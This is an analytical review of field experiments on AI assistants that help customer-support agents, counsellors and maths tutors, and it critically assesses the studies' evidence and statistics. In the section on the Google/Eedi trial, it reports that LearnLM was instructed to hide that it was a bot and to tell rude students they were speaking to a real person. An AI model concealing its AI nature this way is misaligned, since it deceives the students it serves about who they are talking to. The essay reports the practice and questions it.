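All of these results compare coached agents with uncoached ones. Given the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found, the 36% gain among the weakest agents might seem a reason to replace them, but the assistant couldn't have taken over their work in 2020 because it made no suggestion in 30% to 40% of chats. Current models could handle far more of those chats, so the comparison with AI alone is more pressing now.

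### When the assistant failed

Outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, a software engineer's load test crashed the system, and the share of chats without suggestions jumped to almost 100%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the AI firm's reports on its worst outages to find periods when agents who were used to the assistant had to work without it. They measured how long chats lasted because they had no record of whether each chat had solved the customer's problem.

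During outages, when agents had no suggestions on the screen, their speed depended on how long they had been using the assistant. One month after getting it, they were not much faster than before they had it. After three months, they were clearly faster, which suggests they had learned from it. Agents who had learned nothing should have gone back to their old speed, or become slower if they had lost skill.

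When the assistant was working, by contrast, chats became 10% to 15% shorter almost immediately and stayed that way. One would expect this if suggestions save agents time from the first day, but agents need weeks to learn to do the same thing themselves.

The researchers also split agents by how closely they had followed suggestions in their first month. Agents who followed them closely soon became faster during outages, while those who often ignored them showed no such improvement, even after months of access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that agents learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts. For example, an agent who has never paused to recap a customer's problem has to try it before she can discover that customers like it.

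That is encouraging, because the agents who relied most on the assistant could have been the ones who struggled most without it. But nobody randomly assigned agents to follow suggestions, so the close followers may simply be people who take advice well. If so, they might also have learned more from their managers' weekly feedback.

Chats during outages were 15% to 25% shorter than before the rollout, a bigger improvement than when the assistant was working. It is more likely that outages happened to coincide with easier chats, or affected a different mix of agents, than that agents did better with a broken assistant. Some outages, for instance, affected only agents who logged in after the crash. The estimates are also noisy. If differences like these can distort the overall figure, they could also have produced some of the apparent learning, although they would have to vary with both time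 since adoption and how closely agents followed suggestions.

Short outages also can't show how long a skill lasts. An agent who has read suggestions all week can probably remember the useful ones for an afternoon, but might not a few months later. The outage analysis measures only how long chats take. The best agents spent extra time on questions at the start of a chat, so an agent who got faster by skipping those questions would appear to have improved despite becoming worse at diagnosis.

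The outage analysis compares agents' speed with their own speed before the rollout, but new hires who had the assistant from their first day have no such baseline. The outages are therefore some evidence that existing agents don't lose skills over a few months, but little evidence about whether beginners fail to develop them.

A larger study may help show whether gains come from workers improving or from weaker workers leaving. In *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, Bloom and Moore (2026) registered an analysis of a randomised experiment with thousands of sales and support staff at a technology company, some of whom got AI tools that listened to calls and suggested what to say. They also plan to measure later learning, but have not reported results yet. The company gave everyone the tools after the experiment, so the design has no planned period in which staff who had used the tools work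 without them.

### What happens if top agents copy the assistant

The assistant got much of its advice from top agents, who gained least from using it. Their use of it could make later versions worse. If a tax rule changes, for example, customers may start asking a question no agent has seen. A strong agent working without the assistant would find a good answer, and her chat would become an example for the next version of the model. If she sends whatever the assistant suggests instead, the next version learns from a slightly worse answer that the previous version wrote.

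Some of this had started to happen. Top agents increased their use of suggestions as quickly as everyone else, and the wording of high- and low-skilled agents became more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, their similarity rose from 0.55 to 0.61. For comparison, an agent's chats from one month to the next scored 0.67. Less skilled agents changed their wording more, so most of the convergence was probably weaker agents coming to sound like stronger ones, which the company wanted.

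Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that the assistant was getting worse. Agents who joined late, and so started with a more recent version, gained as much in their first month as those who joined early. But the rollout lasted only months, and the company's products and customers' questions were fairly stable. A decline would show up sooner in a business where the right answers change every few weeks.

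The company's bonuses, which managers estimated at 20% to 40% of an agent's pay, usually rewarded handling more chats and resolving them. An agent who spent an extra ten minutes finding a better solution could lose money, even if the model later suggested her solution to thousands of colleagues. One remedy is to pay strong agents to write good examples as a separate job. A manager told the researchers that some contact centres already had skilled workers reviewing the AI's suggestions and writing better ones.

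Newer models depend less on a company's top agents for general skills such as calming an angry customer. They still need a source for the fix to last week's software bug, such as an agent's chat, an engineer's notes or their own testing.

### AI coaches for sales staff

Before ChatGPT, companies already used AI to coach sales staff after their calls. Luo, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents*, ran randomised field experiments on software that analysed agents' conversations with customers and gave them feedback. Sales managers normally did this coaching, so the first experiment compared an AI coach with a human one.

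Luo, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Coaching Sales Agents?*, found that middle-ranked agents benefited most from having the AI coach instead of a manager. The lowest-ranked struggled with the amount of feedback it gave them, and the highest-ranked disliked taking advice from software. In a second experiment, they cut down the feedback, and low-ranked agents improved. In a third, AI and human coaches together did better than either alone. They advised companies to aim AI coaches at particular agents and to stop treating human and AI coaching as alternatives.

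The weakest workers gained most from live suggestions at the software company, but not from the AI sales coach. The format may explain the difference. A struggling agent can send a suggested reply straight away, but a long list of faults only helps if she understands it and remembers it on the next call. The sales coach experiments predate modern language models, which can easily write a short, simple note, so the problem of too much feedback may be due more to that coach's design than to AI coaching in general.

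Coaching still seems to work when AI analyses the calls and a person coaches the agent. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied 147 phone agents at a European financial company. Most had a one-to-one session with a trainer about every two weeks. Trainers used to choose three calls to review, and agents sometimes complained that the calls weren't typical. In 2023, the company gave trainers software that analysed every call. It recorded, for example, how long the agent had kept the customer on hold and how often she used filler words. The trainer decided what to pass on, and agents never used the software themselves.

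Calls became about a minute (9%) shorter overall, 17% shorter for newer agents and 7% for longer-serving ones. Newer agents put customers on hold less, while experienced agents mostly spoke more concisely. Customer satisfaction rose slightly, though that could be chance. Agents had no AI help during calls, so the improvement was in their own skills, as with the tutors who got feedback after lessons.

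Fouarge and colleagues point out that 9% is close to the 8.5% reduction in chat time from live suggestions at the software company, and conclude that using AI to improve training may work as well as giving workers live help. This is possible, but the two companies had different customers, and the phone study is much less precise than one would expect from 180,000 calls, because the company introduced the software team by team and had only five teams. Anything else that happened to one team, such as its trainer having a good year, could affect the result. The control group also included many veterans who were exempt from the standard training, although the estimates held up when the researchers left them out.

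### Assisted agents at Alibaba

The largest randomised test of live suggestions ran for four weeks in early 2024 at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report on 5,940 agents, all with less than a year in the job, who dealt with returns, refunds and other problems after a sale. Alibaba randomly gave about half of them an assistant that showed two lines of text, one identifying the customer's problem and the other proposing a solution.

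Offering agents the assistant cut the time they took to identify the problem by 7.9%, but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%. Average customer ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. These effects are small partly because agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using a suggestion had effects about four times as large.

The assistant made no difference to whether customers came back with the same problem within three days, which they did after 38% of chats. The null result is convincing because the 95% interval extends only about 0.4 percentage points either side of zero. The assistant probably had no effect because Alibaba's rules determined what agents could offer. It could help an agent explain a refund decision sooner and more clearly, but the agent still couldn't make a different decision. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*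 (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reports a second Alibaba experiment, found that letting AI answer customers under a worker's supervision lowered ratings for those chats, while ratings rose modestly for the chats workers still handled themselves.

When agents used a suggestion, they sent it unedited about four times out of five. They also seemed to do little to separate good suggestions from bad ones. The lowest-rated fifth of agents used 40% of suggestions that matched the problem category they later recorded for the chat, and 37% of those that didn't. For the highest-rated fifth, the figures were 20% and 16%. A mismatch isn't always the AI's mistake, since the agent may have recorded the wrong category.

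#### Did the best agents get worse?

Ni and colleagues found much bigger differences between agents than Brynjolfsson and colleagues had. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth and lowered them by 0.28 for the highest-rated fifth. Customers of the highest-rated agents also became slightly more likely to come back with the same problem. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and the researchers think the assistant led top agents to switch between them more. Top agents who used it spent about 27% longer away from a given chat (an imprecise estimate) and took 9% longer to reply.

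The rating changes are suspiciously large for an assistant that offers two lines at the start of a chat. An effect of 0.81 is about 19 times the average. Regression to the mean could explain part of it. The researchers grouped agents by their ratings in the four weeks before the experiment, so some agents will have landed in the bottom group through bad luck. They would tend to do better the following month with or without an assistant, and lucky agents in the top group would tend to do worse.

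Comparing agents only with control agents from the same group should remove this problem, but the published figures give some reason to doubt that it did. The average for the lowest-rated agents with the assistant rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98. If the assistant caused a rise of 0.81, similar agents without it didn't improve at all, which would be surprising after an unusually bad month.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for the same problem, regression to the mean, and found no strong sign of it. Productivity rose in the top, middle and bottom thirds alike. The small decline in quality they found among top agents is therefore more believable than the large one at Alibaba. A company that already has excellent agents has good reason to make the assistant optional for them and to watch their resolution rates, but no good reason to expect their ratings to fall sharply.

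### Difficult conversations and agents' mood

Suggestions may also help less when customers complain about something the agent can't fix. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises an experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 agents and more than 250,000 chats at an American meal delivery company. The company randomised when agents got an AI assistant during 2021. Agents with the assistant replied 22% faster, and their messages scored higher on empathy. Customers who wanted to cancel a subscription became noticeably more positive, but the mood of customers with repeat complaints barely improved, perhaps because a kinder reply doesn't fix a recurring problem such as late deliveries.

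Fast replies could backfire. When a customer had just given up on a chatbot and the human agent answered very quickly, the customer suspected that the agent was another bot. A longer delay improved the customer's mood in those chats, so an agent with an AI assistant may do better to wait a few seconds before replying.

The assistant also affected how agents felt about the job. Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, asked agents at the company to rate their mood on a seven-point scale at the end of each day. Agents who worked only on chat became about two points happier once they had the assistant. Those who also answered phone calls or emails, where they had no AI help, became about one point less happy overall. The drop came on the days they worked without it. Zhang and Narayandas think these agents had got used to the easier work and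 now found the rest more frustrating.

The company didn't randomly assign agents to channels, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the result complicates the finding that fewer new agents quit when they had an assistant, because an employer that uses AI for only part of the job may make the other part harder to bear. After getting the assistant, agents were also less likely to report being very happy, though they also had fewer bad days. In interviews, they said solving a customer's problem was rewarding, and Zhang and Narayandas suspect that clicking on a suggested reply was less rewarding.

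## Coaching counsellors and peer supporters

A conversation with someone in distress seldom has as clear a result as a customer support chat, which usually ends with the problem either solved or not. Researchers who study AI coaching for counsellors have therefore mostly scored what the counsellor writes. They have tested two main designs. In one, AI suggests changes to a message before the supporter sends it. In the other, a trainee practises with a client simulated by a language model and gets feedback on her replies.

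### Edits before the message goes out

TalkLife is an online platform where people post about their troubles and other users, mostly untrained, reply as peer supporters. In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested a tool called HAILEY with 300 of these supporters in 2021. Suppose someone posts that their job gets more stressful every day, and a supporter types "Don't worry! I'm there for you." If the supporter asks for help, HAILEY might suggest replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" and adding "Have you tried talking to your boss?" The supporter can accept each change with a click, edit it, ask for another or ignore it. The model, adapted from OpenAI's early GPT-2, was trained by trial and error to make edits that raise a message's empathy score while keeping it fluent and relevant.

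The researchers randomly assigned 139 participants to use HAILEY, while the other 161 wrote alone. Everyone first had brief training in empathy, then replied to ten old TalkLife posts. The researchers left out posts about suicide and self-harm. They also ran the study outside the platform, so nobody in distress received the replies.

Fifty other TalkLife users compared pairs of replies to the same post. They judged the reply written with HAILEY more empathic 47% of the time and the unaided reply more empathic 37% of the time, and saw no difference in the rest. A classifier also scored each reply's empathy from 0 to 6 on a scale based on psychological theory. Replies written with HAILEY averaged 1.77 and unaided replies averaged 1.48, a difference of 19.6%.

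That percentage amounts to only 0.29 points on a six-point scale. HAILEY's model had also learned to raise scores on the same scale, so the classifier may score its edits higher than a reader would. The human comparisons are better evidence, and they show a modest effect. Excluding ties, raters chose the reply written with HAILEY about 56% of the time.

The control group's replies scored 0.37 points higher than the replies those posts had originally received on TalkLife, a bigger gap than HAILEY produced. The study may have attracted unusually caring supporters, but the short training and the instruction to write empathically could also have helped, and a platform can provide both without AI.

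HAILEY helped more when people found it hard to write supportive replies. Among the 91 participants who reported difficulty, replies scored an average of 1.74 with the tool and 1.25 without it, a 39% difference. Among everyone else, the difference was 12%. But the researchers asked about difficulty after the task, when HAILEY could already have changed the answer. Someone who would have struggled alone might have found the task easy with help and been counted in the other group. Participants reported their experience with peer support before the task, so HAILEY couldn't have affected those answers. Replies scored 34% higher with HAILEY among people new to peer support, and 13% higher among the rest.

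About 70% of the participants with HAILEY said they felt more confident about providing support afterwards. This is weak evidence that they became more skilled, since tutors in the Tutor CoPilot trial were equally sure they had improved whether or not they had the tool. Participants who had HAILEY but never consulted it wrote the least empathic replies, averaging 1.13, while the control group, which also had no help, averaged 1.48. The people who ignored HAILEY were therefore probably putting in less effort to begin with, though Sharma and colleagues suggest that consulting it could have helped them.

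A higher empathy score also doesn't guarantee a better reply. Counsellors in training learn not to give unrequested advice early in a conversation, such as "Have you tried talking to your boss?" Sim, Lee and Choo (2025), in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, had 12 trained peer supporters chat with a simulated client while AI suggested replies. Six mental health professionals reviewed the sessions and repeatedly noticed that the supporters missed signs of distress and gave advice too early. All the supporters received suggestions, so the study can't show whether the AI made these problems better or worse. The professionals also applied standards that peer supporters don't entirely share, because talking about one's own experience is part of a peer supporter's role.

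### Suggestions on a live crisis line

HAILEY's users had time to think, and no one was waiting for an answer. In *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) studied a tool used in much harder conditions, on a WhatsApp crisis line in India where counsellors may handle several clients at once. Since March 2025, counsellors there have been able to request a complete draft at any point in a chat, then send, edit or discard it. This is close to approved drafts, except that the counsellor decides whether AI writes anything.

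The researchers examined 94,209 messages from 108 counsellors over seven months. In about 70% of cases, the counsellor either rejected the draft or sent it almost unchanged. Separate figures for each would help, because rejecting a draft suggests independent judgement, while sending it almost unchanged may suggest reliance.

Counsellors removed a question from the draft in 55% of the other 27,778 messages, often to let the client lead the conversation. They took out expressions of empathy in 34% and added them in only 7.5%. This raises doubts about any study that treats more empathy as better. TalkLife's untrained users may well need help expressing empathy, but most of the crisis counsellors who answered a survey had postgraduate degrees in psychology, and the drafts they were editing contained too much of it.

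In that survey of 56 counsellors, 98% found the tool helpful, 79% said it reduced their stress and 70% said it improved their skills. The researchers surveyed only people who had used it for at least a month, which excluded those who had tried it and given up. In interviews, counsellors were more worried. One feared that relying on drafts would leave them unprepared when they moved from text to phone calls, and another avoided the tool to learn the work properly. Their concerns were reasonable, because the survey asked only whether counsellors felt more skilled, and the study did not test them without the tool.

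Most of the 20 counsellors interviewed also worried about authenticity, and 16% of those surveyed mentioned clients asking whether they were talking to an AI. Clients also voiced this suspicion in 1.5% of the line's conversations that involved no AI, so removing the tool wouldn't end it. The 15 participants in *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing assistant for online peer support, had similar concerns. The assistant made replies less burdensome to write, but participants still wanted to decide what to say and how to say it. People tend to feel less heard once they learn that a comforting message came from AI, so a better-worded message may do less good if the recipient suspects AI wrote it.

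### Practising on a simulated client

Trainee counsellors have long practised on classmates or actors, with a supervisor commenting afterwards. Language models can play the client and provide the comments. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, tested whether trainees need both the simulated practice and the feedback.

The CARE system used OpenAI's GPT-4o to play clients that experienced counsellors had helped design, such as a veteran trying to regain contact with his children. The simulated clients were instructed to behave like difficult real ones, for example by doubting encouragement and resisting advice. After the trainee sent each reply, a second model, trained on feedback written by experts, pointed out the reply's strengths and weaknesses, explained what it should have aimed for and offered an alternative.

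The 94 participants had some background in psychology, nursing or a related field, but less than a year of counselling experience. Each had a ten-minute text chat with one simulated client, practised with a second for 20 minutes, then had another ten-minute chat with a third. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to get feedback during the practice. No one received feedback on the last chat until it ended, so it tested what trainees could do without help, though only a few minutes after practising.

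Classifiers then labelled every reply in the first and last chats. The table shows how the share of replies with each feature changed, in percentage points.

| Feature of the reply | Practice alone | Practice plus feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 | 15.0 |
| Strong reflection (restating what the client has expressed) | +1.4 | +3.7 | 2.3 |
| Strong question | +2.4 | +6.6 | 4.1 |
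| Poor suggestion (lower is better) | −5.9 | −5.5 | 0.4 |

Only the difference in empathy between the groups is statistically significant, and it comes mostly from a fall in empathy among trainees who practised alone. Louie and colleagues also conclude that feedback improved reflections and questions, because both rose in the feedback group. But both also rose a little in the other group, and the difference between the groups could easily be chance. Going by the published p-values, neither rise in the feedback group remains significant after the paper's own correction for testing many outcomes.

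Louie and colleagues think trainees who practised without feedback became less empathic because they learned from how the client reacted. Clients resisted advice, so trainees in both groups saw their suggestions fail and made fewer poor ones. But the clients didn't respond differently to empathic replies, so trainees without feedback had no reason to keep writing them. The last client also said less about her feelings than the first, which probably led trainees to ask for information at the expense of empathy. This difference between clients can explain the fall in empathy within the practice-only group, but not the gap between the groups, since both met the same client.

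The two groups also finished with different ideas of a counsellor's job. After the last chat, 48% of those who had practised without feedback said they had used suggestions well, compared with 14% of those who had received it. Some in the group without feedback had responded to a client's resistance by rewording the same advice. That group also became more confident in their listening skills, which include reflecting a client's feelings, even as their empathy scores fell. A training programme that offers only simulated clients could therefore produce counsellors who are more confident but slightly worse at listening.

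A simulated client that opened up after an empathic reply might teach more on its own, but trainees would still have to happen to write such a reply first, whereas feedback gave them an example. Trainees who saw more strongly empathic alternatives during practice showed more empathy in the last chat, though the same wasn't true of questions or reflections.

The feedback also had faults. One trainee received criticism on six of seven replies and felt that nothing would satisfy the AI. Another noticed that the AI advised against an open question and then recommended one. *Classroom Integration of AI-Simulated Patients and Automated Feedback in Doctoral Psychotherapy Training* (2026) attributes such contradictions to models that judge each reply separately. More seriously, a participant with experience of addiction work said the feedback kept encouraging empathy in a case where the participant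 would have called child protection services.

The scoring also has a weakness, because the classifiers learned from the same expert comments as the feedback model. If those experts overvalued a certain kind of reply, the AI would have taught trainees to use it and the classifiers would have scored it highly. The study also had no group that trained without AI, so it can't show how CARE compares with a good lecture or role-play with a classmate. *The effect of AI-enabled virtual patient simulation on training outcomes and insecurities* (2026) did include such a comparison. It randomly assigned 87 psychology students and trainee therapists to simulated patients with automated feedback or to videos of role-play. Both groups felt more competent afterwards, and the simulated patients had no clear advantage.

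### Does suggested empathy train the supporter?

The HAILEY study measured only messages written with the tool available, so it can't show whether supporters learned anything from the edits. *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance* (2026) has the same limitation. In its experiment, 22 novice counsellors revised ten replies after receiving AI feedback on them, while 21 others revised without help. The feedback improved the revisions, according to the researchers' own scoring model, but the novices were not tested on a new client.

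A study of ClientBot, an earlier simulated client, came closer to testing skill. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists* (da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 sources, describes this randomised study of 151 people who were not therapists. With feedback on the screen, the share of their replies that were reflections was 91% higher than in a comparison group, and after the feedback stopped it was still 76% higher. Participants could therefore produce most of the improvement without feedback, at least in the short term and with a simulated client.

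A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 Americans from the general public comfort an AI playing someone with a problem such as a lost job or a parent's illness. Each participant had three four-minute chats. Between chats, some got personal feedback from an AI coach, some watched two short videos of a human coach, some got both and some got neither. The AI coach raised empathy scores in the later chats by 0.98 SD, the videos raised them by 0.55 SD, and the two together raised them by 1.26 SD.

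Participants wrote without suggestions on the screen, and they reused one of the coach's complete phrases in only about 1% of conversations. Around a quarter of conversations contained a fragment of one, three or more words long, such as "tell me more". Participants also gave less unsolicited advice and were less likely to dismiss the other person's feelings, so they seem to have done more than memorise a few stock sentences.

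The size of the effect is harder to judge, because a language model scored the chats on the same six habits that the coach taught. Independent human raters tended to prefer the chats that the model scored higher, but they barely noticed small differences. Kumar and colleagues say an observer would prefer the reply written after coaching about two-thirds of the time. The curve they fitted to the raters' choices gives a figure nearer 58%, close to the result for HAILEY.

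The same experiment suggests that better wording may be more than a superficial improvement. How empathic people considered themselves had almost no relationship with how much empathy they expressed. After a chat, 87% believed they had shown a good deal of understanding, but the model's rating supported this in only 9% of cases. If many people care but don't know how to show it, wording may be what they need to learn. A supporter could learn some of it by reading HAILEY's edits and thinking about why they are better, but could also insert the edits without learning anything.

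Comparing their own replies with an AI's may help trainee counsellors. Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, tested CARE in a graduate therapy course with 25 students. After each practice session, the software randomly assigned students to get AI feedback or not, and to reflect on particular replies or on the whole session. Students found it most useful to compare their replies with the AI's line by line. In these comparisons, they changed 15 of 17 replies, and in ten of those they combined the AI's version with their own.

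But students who had done this asked strong questions less often in their next session. This could be due to chance, since the researchers tested four skills in a small class. The students may also have been trying techniques that the classifiers didn't measure, because the course had moved beyond basic listening. Either way, trainees' enthusiasm for a feedback tool doesn't reliably predict how they will perform.

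### Whether clients recover

None of these coaching studies measured whether anyone in distress recovered. Sharma and colleagues measured empathy instead, and justify this by citing research in which clients of more empathic therapists improve more. That link is a correlation, and the client's improvement may cause part of it, because it's easier to sound warm and understanding with a client who is getting better.

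Research on feedback written by people is also discouraging. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* describes a trial by Weck and colleagues in which trainee therapists in Germany treated patients for depression over 20 weekly sessions. Independent raters scored the trainees' competence, and some trainees received their scores with brief suggestions. The feedback made them more competent, but their patients' depression and the relationship between patient and therapist improved no more than they did for trainees who received no feedback. Da Silva and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which supervision had a small effect on patients' symptoms that could have been due to chance. An AI coach may therefore match a human supervisor and still make no measurable difference to clients.

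There is very little evidence on how AI coaching of therapists affects their clients. da Silva and colleagues mention a university clinic where depression and anxiety fell while therapists had AI-supported supervision, but the clients were also receiving therapy, which could account for the whole improvement. A planned study of crisis counsellors in Portland, Oregon, registered as *Using AI to enhance crisis counseling for suicide prevention*, would be more relevant because it is designed to measure how AI feedback affects both counsellors' performance and their clients. The study is sponsored by Lyssn, which makes the tool and was co-founded by one of HAILEY's researchers. With about 50 participants, it could easily miss a modest effect on clients.

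In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) used a weekly questionnaire to measure anxiety in Swedish adults in online therapy. People who got AI-written feedback improved about as much as those who got a therapist's, though the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful disadvantage. Every AI message was a draft approved by a psychologist, so the trial provides little evidence about whether AI can make a therapist better.

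A crisis line could test coaching on a much larger scale. According to *Adapting from Downturns* (2026), the American service Crisis Text Line randomly assigns the people who contact it to volunteer counsellors, who take about three months on average to reach 50 conversations. Researchers could give half of a group of new volunteers live suggestions during their first 50 conversations, then switch the suggestions off and compare both halves over the next 50. Because each counsellor would get a similar mix of texters, a lasting difference in how texters felt afterwards would be good evidence that the suggestions had trained the counsellors. If the difference disappeared when the suggestions stopped, the suggestions would have improved only the messages written with their help. Fewer than half of volunteers get past 50 conversations, so the researchers would also have to check whether the suggestions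 had affected which volunteers stayed.

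## AI drafts the reply and a human approves it

The best evidence on approved drafts comes from a seven-week trial that Google and the education company Eedi ran in five British secondary schools in May and June 2025. Eedi's maths platform uses multiple-choice questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. Each wrong answer corresponds to a known misconception, so a student's wrong answer usually shows what she has misunderstood.

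### From a wrong answer to an approved reply

In the system that *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes, a wrong answer to the first question in a unit alerted a team of on-call tutors, and one of them opened a chat. A student might, for example, have picked 2/6 as the sum of 1/4 and 1/2. In a supervised session, the platform then sent LearnLM the question, the student's answer, and Eedi's explanations of the correct answer and the misconception. LearnLM only had to find a good next thing to say, without having to solve the problem or work out why the student had gone wrong.

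Google had made LearnLM by adapting Gemini 2.0 Flash for teaching. Gemini 2.0 Flash is now several generations behind. LearnLM's instructions were to keep messages short, ask one question at a time and never give away the answer. The tutor read each draft and approved it if she would have been happy to send it as her own. Otherwise, she edited or rewrote it until she was. She reviewed about eight drafts in a typical session.

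All 17 tutors were qualified teachers, and ten had taught for more than ten years. That makes this a harder test for AI than the Tutor CoPilot trial, where tutors had been with the company for less than two years on average.

Students knew from the consent process that their tutors might use AI, but the chat window looked the same with or without it. LearnLM was instructed to hide that it was a bot, and was given a reply for rude students reminding them that they were speaking to a real person. That was more or less true while a tutor approved every message, but a company couldn't honestly remove the tutor and leave everything else the same. Students might also respond differently if they knew their tutor was a machine.

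### Two rounds of random assignment

The researchers randomly assigned 165 students aged 13 to 15 to receive either pre-written hints (91) or tutoring (74). Each time a student in the tutoring group needed help, the platform randomly chose either a tutor working alone or a tutor supervising LearnLM, so the same student could have a human tutor for one topic and LearnLM for the next.

With this design, differences between students hardly affect the comparison between LearnLM and human tutors, so even a small trial can be informative. The comparison with hints is weaker because it compares two groups of students, and students who cancelled a chat before the first message arrived counted as having received a hint. Impatient students may therefore have made hints look worse than they are.

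The table shows success rates after adjusting for students' earlier performance.

| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor's approval | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on retrying the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
| Correct on any later question in the unit, including the retry | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
| Correct on the first question of the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25% |

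Success on the retry is weak evidence of learning, because the student has just discussed that question with a tutor. Succeeding on any later question is also easier than it sounds. A student who guesses has a one in three chance on the retry, then gets two attempts at a new question with four options. The chance of failing every time is 2/3 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/3, so a student who only guesses will succeed two times out of three.

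The question on the next topic is a better test because it was new and students answered it without help, though it was only one multiple-choice question on the same day. Students who had needed no help on the previous topic got it right 69.0% of the time, so those who had worked with LearnLM nearly caught up with them. Human tutors working alone beat pre-written hints by only 4.6 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 9.7, so even experienced teachers may have helped little more than the hints did once the student moved on.

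### How sure is the 5.5-point advantage?

On the next topic, students did 5.5 percentage points better after a session with LearnLM than after one with a human tutor alone. The researchers put the probability of a real advantage at 93.6%, although the 95% credible interval, −1.4 to 12.4, includes zero. It includes zero because it leaves out only 2.5% of the probability at each end, and the probability that LearnLM was no better is 6.4%.

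The advantage may also be real but small. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, there is about a one in six chance that it is less than 2 points, or negative. A school that has to choose one arrangement could reasonably act on those odds, but someone claiming that AI drafts improve on expert tutors would want stronger evidence.

The interval for the difference between LearnLM and human tutors includes zero, so a reader commenting on Eedi's *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children* was right to be cautious. The reader objected that the separate intervals for LearnLM and human tutors overlap, but that isn't quite the right check, since two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is clearly above zero.

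Another reason for caution is that, of the trial's three main outcomes, this one most favoured LearnLM. If LearnLM and human tutors were really equal, the chance of at least one outcome favouring LearnLM this strongly could be as high as about 18% (1 − 0.936³).

The next-topic figures also cover only students who went on to the next unit the same day. Students did this after 75% of sessions with human tutors and 70% of sessions with LearnLM. The gap could be due to chance, but chats with LearnLM probably took longer, and slower students may have run out of time. The gap would have closed if about 20 more students had moved on after LearnLM. If those students had got 40% of the questions right, LearnLM's success rate would have been about 1.5 points lower.

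If the advantage is real, the most likely reason is that LearnLM asked more questions. Bibi Groot, the behavioural scientist who co-led the trial for Eedi, suggests in Eedi's *AI in Education #7* that experienced tutors tended to diagnose a misconception and fix it as quickly as possible, while LearnLM got students to find their own mistakes. This is plausible, though the feedback that got volunteer SAT tutors to ask more questions didn't raise practice test scores. Students may have benefited just from spending longer on the problem.

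### What tutors changed

Tutors approved 2,691 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts (74.4%) without changing a character. The figure rises to 76.4% if it includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to delete an emoji. The median edit changed 59 characters, about the length of a short sentence.

Although tutors left about three-quarters of the drafts unchanged, they must have stepped in at some point in a great many conversations. With eight drafts in a session, they changed about two on average. If the changes had been spread at random, only about one session in ten would have had none (0.744⁸ ≈ 0.09). The true share was probably higher, because changes tend to cluster in difficult conversations.

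The researchers sorted the 926 changed drafts by the main reason for the change.

| Reason | Share of changed drafts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 44.3% | A student has the right answer and LearnLM asks her to explain why. The tutor gives a short explanation instead. |
| Factual or contextual clarity | 33.6% | LearnLM asks what subtracting 0 from 20 means on a graph. The tutor asks how many students are in the class. |
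| Tone | 19.5% | LearnLM starts a reply with "Okay". The tutor changes it to "Great". |

All five tutors the researchers interviewed brought up pacing. LearnLM often kept asking questions after a student had understood and wanted to leave, and some students got so frustrated that they lost interest. Tone mattered in smaller ways. One tutor liked to greet students she had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of past sessions.

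In their main account of why tutors intervened, the researchers focus on pacing and tone and leave out clarity, the second most common reason and the one closest to correcting mistakes. Tutors changed about one draft in twelve for clarity, and most of these drafts were probably confusing or irrelevant rather than false.

### Errors in the approved drafts

The researchers reported only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%, and no harmful content. The 74's *AI tutors, with a little human help, offer ‘reliable’ instruction, study finds* described the results as "near-flawless". But when tutors went back after the trial to flag anything false or harmful, they reviewed only the 926 drafts that tutors had changed, not the 2,691 that tutors had approved.

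The error rate among the drafts they searched was therefore 5 in 926, or about 0.5%. The rate among all drafts is unknown because this method can't find errors that tutors overlooked. If one in a hundred approved drafts was wrong, students would have received 27 errors that the count leaves out. The finding of no harmful content has the same weakness, though a tutor is much less likely to miss a harmful message than a wrong number.

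The five known errors were small. In three, LearnLM misstated the student's answer, once quoting "Certain" when the student had chosen "Impossible". In another it asked for three numbers when there were two, and in the last it put Chinese characters in an English sentence. A student could probably have spotted most of these, since students would know what they had answered.

In one of the errors, LearnLM's draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed it to 3. Because the tutor changed only one character, the draft counts towards the 76.4% that needed no change or a minimal one, even though the edit fixed a wrong answer.

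A high approval rate doesn't show that the drafts were good, either. At Alibaba, the weakest agents were almost as likely to use a mismatched suggestion as a matching one. Eedi's tutors were experienced teachers with a clear duty to check, so they were probably more careful. Someone would have to read the approved drafts to find out whether they were good.

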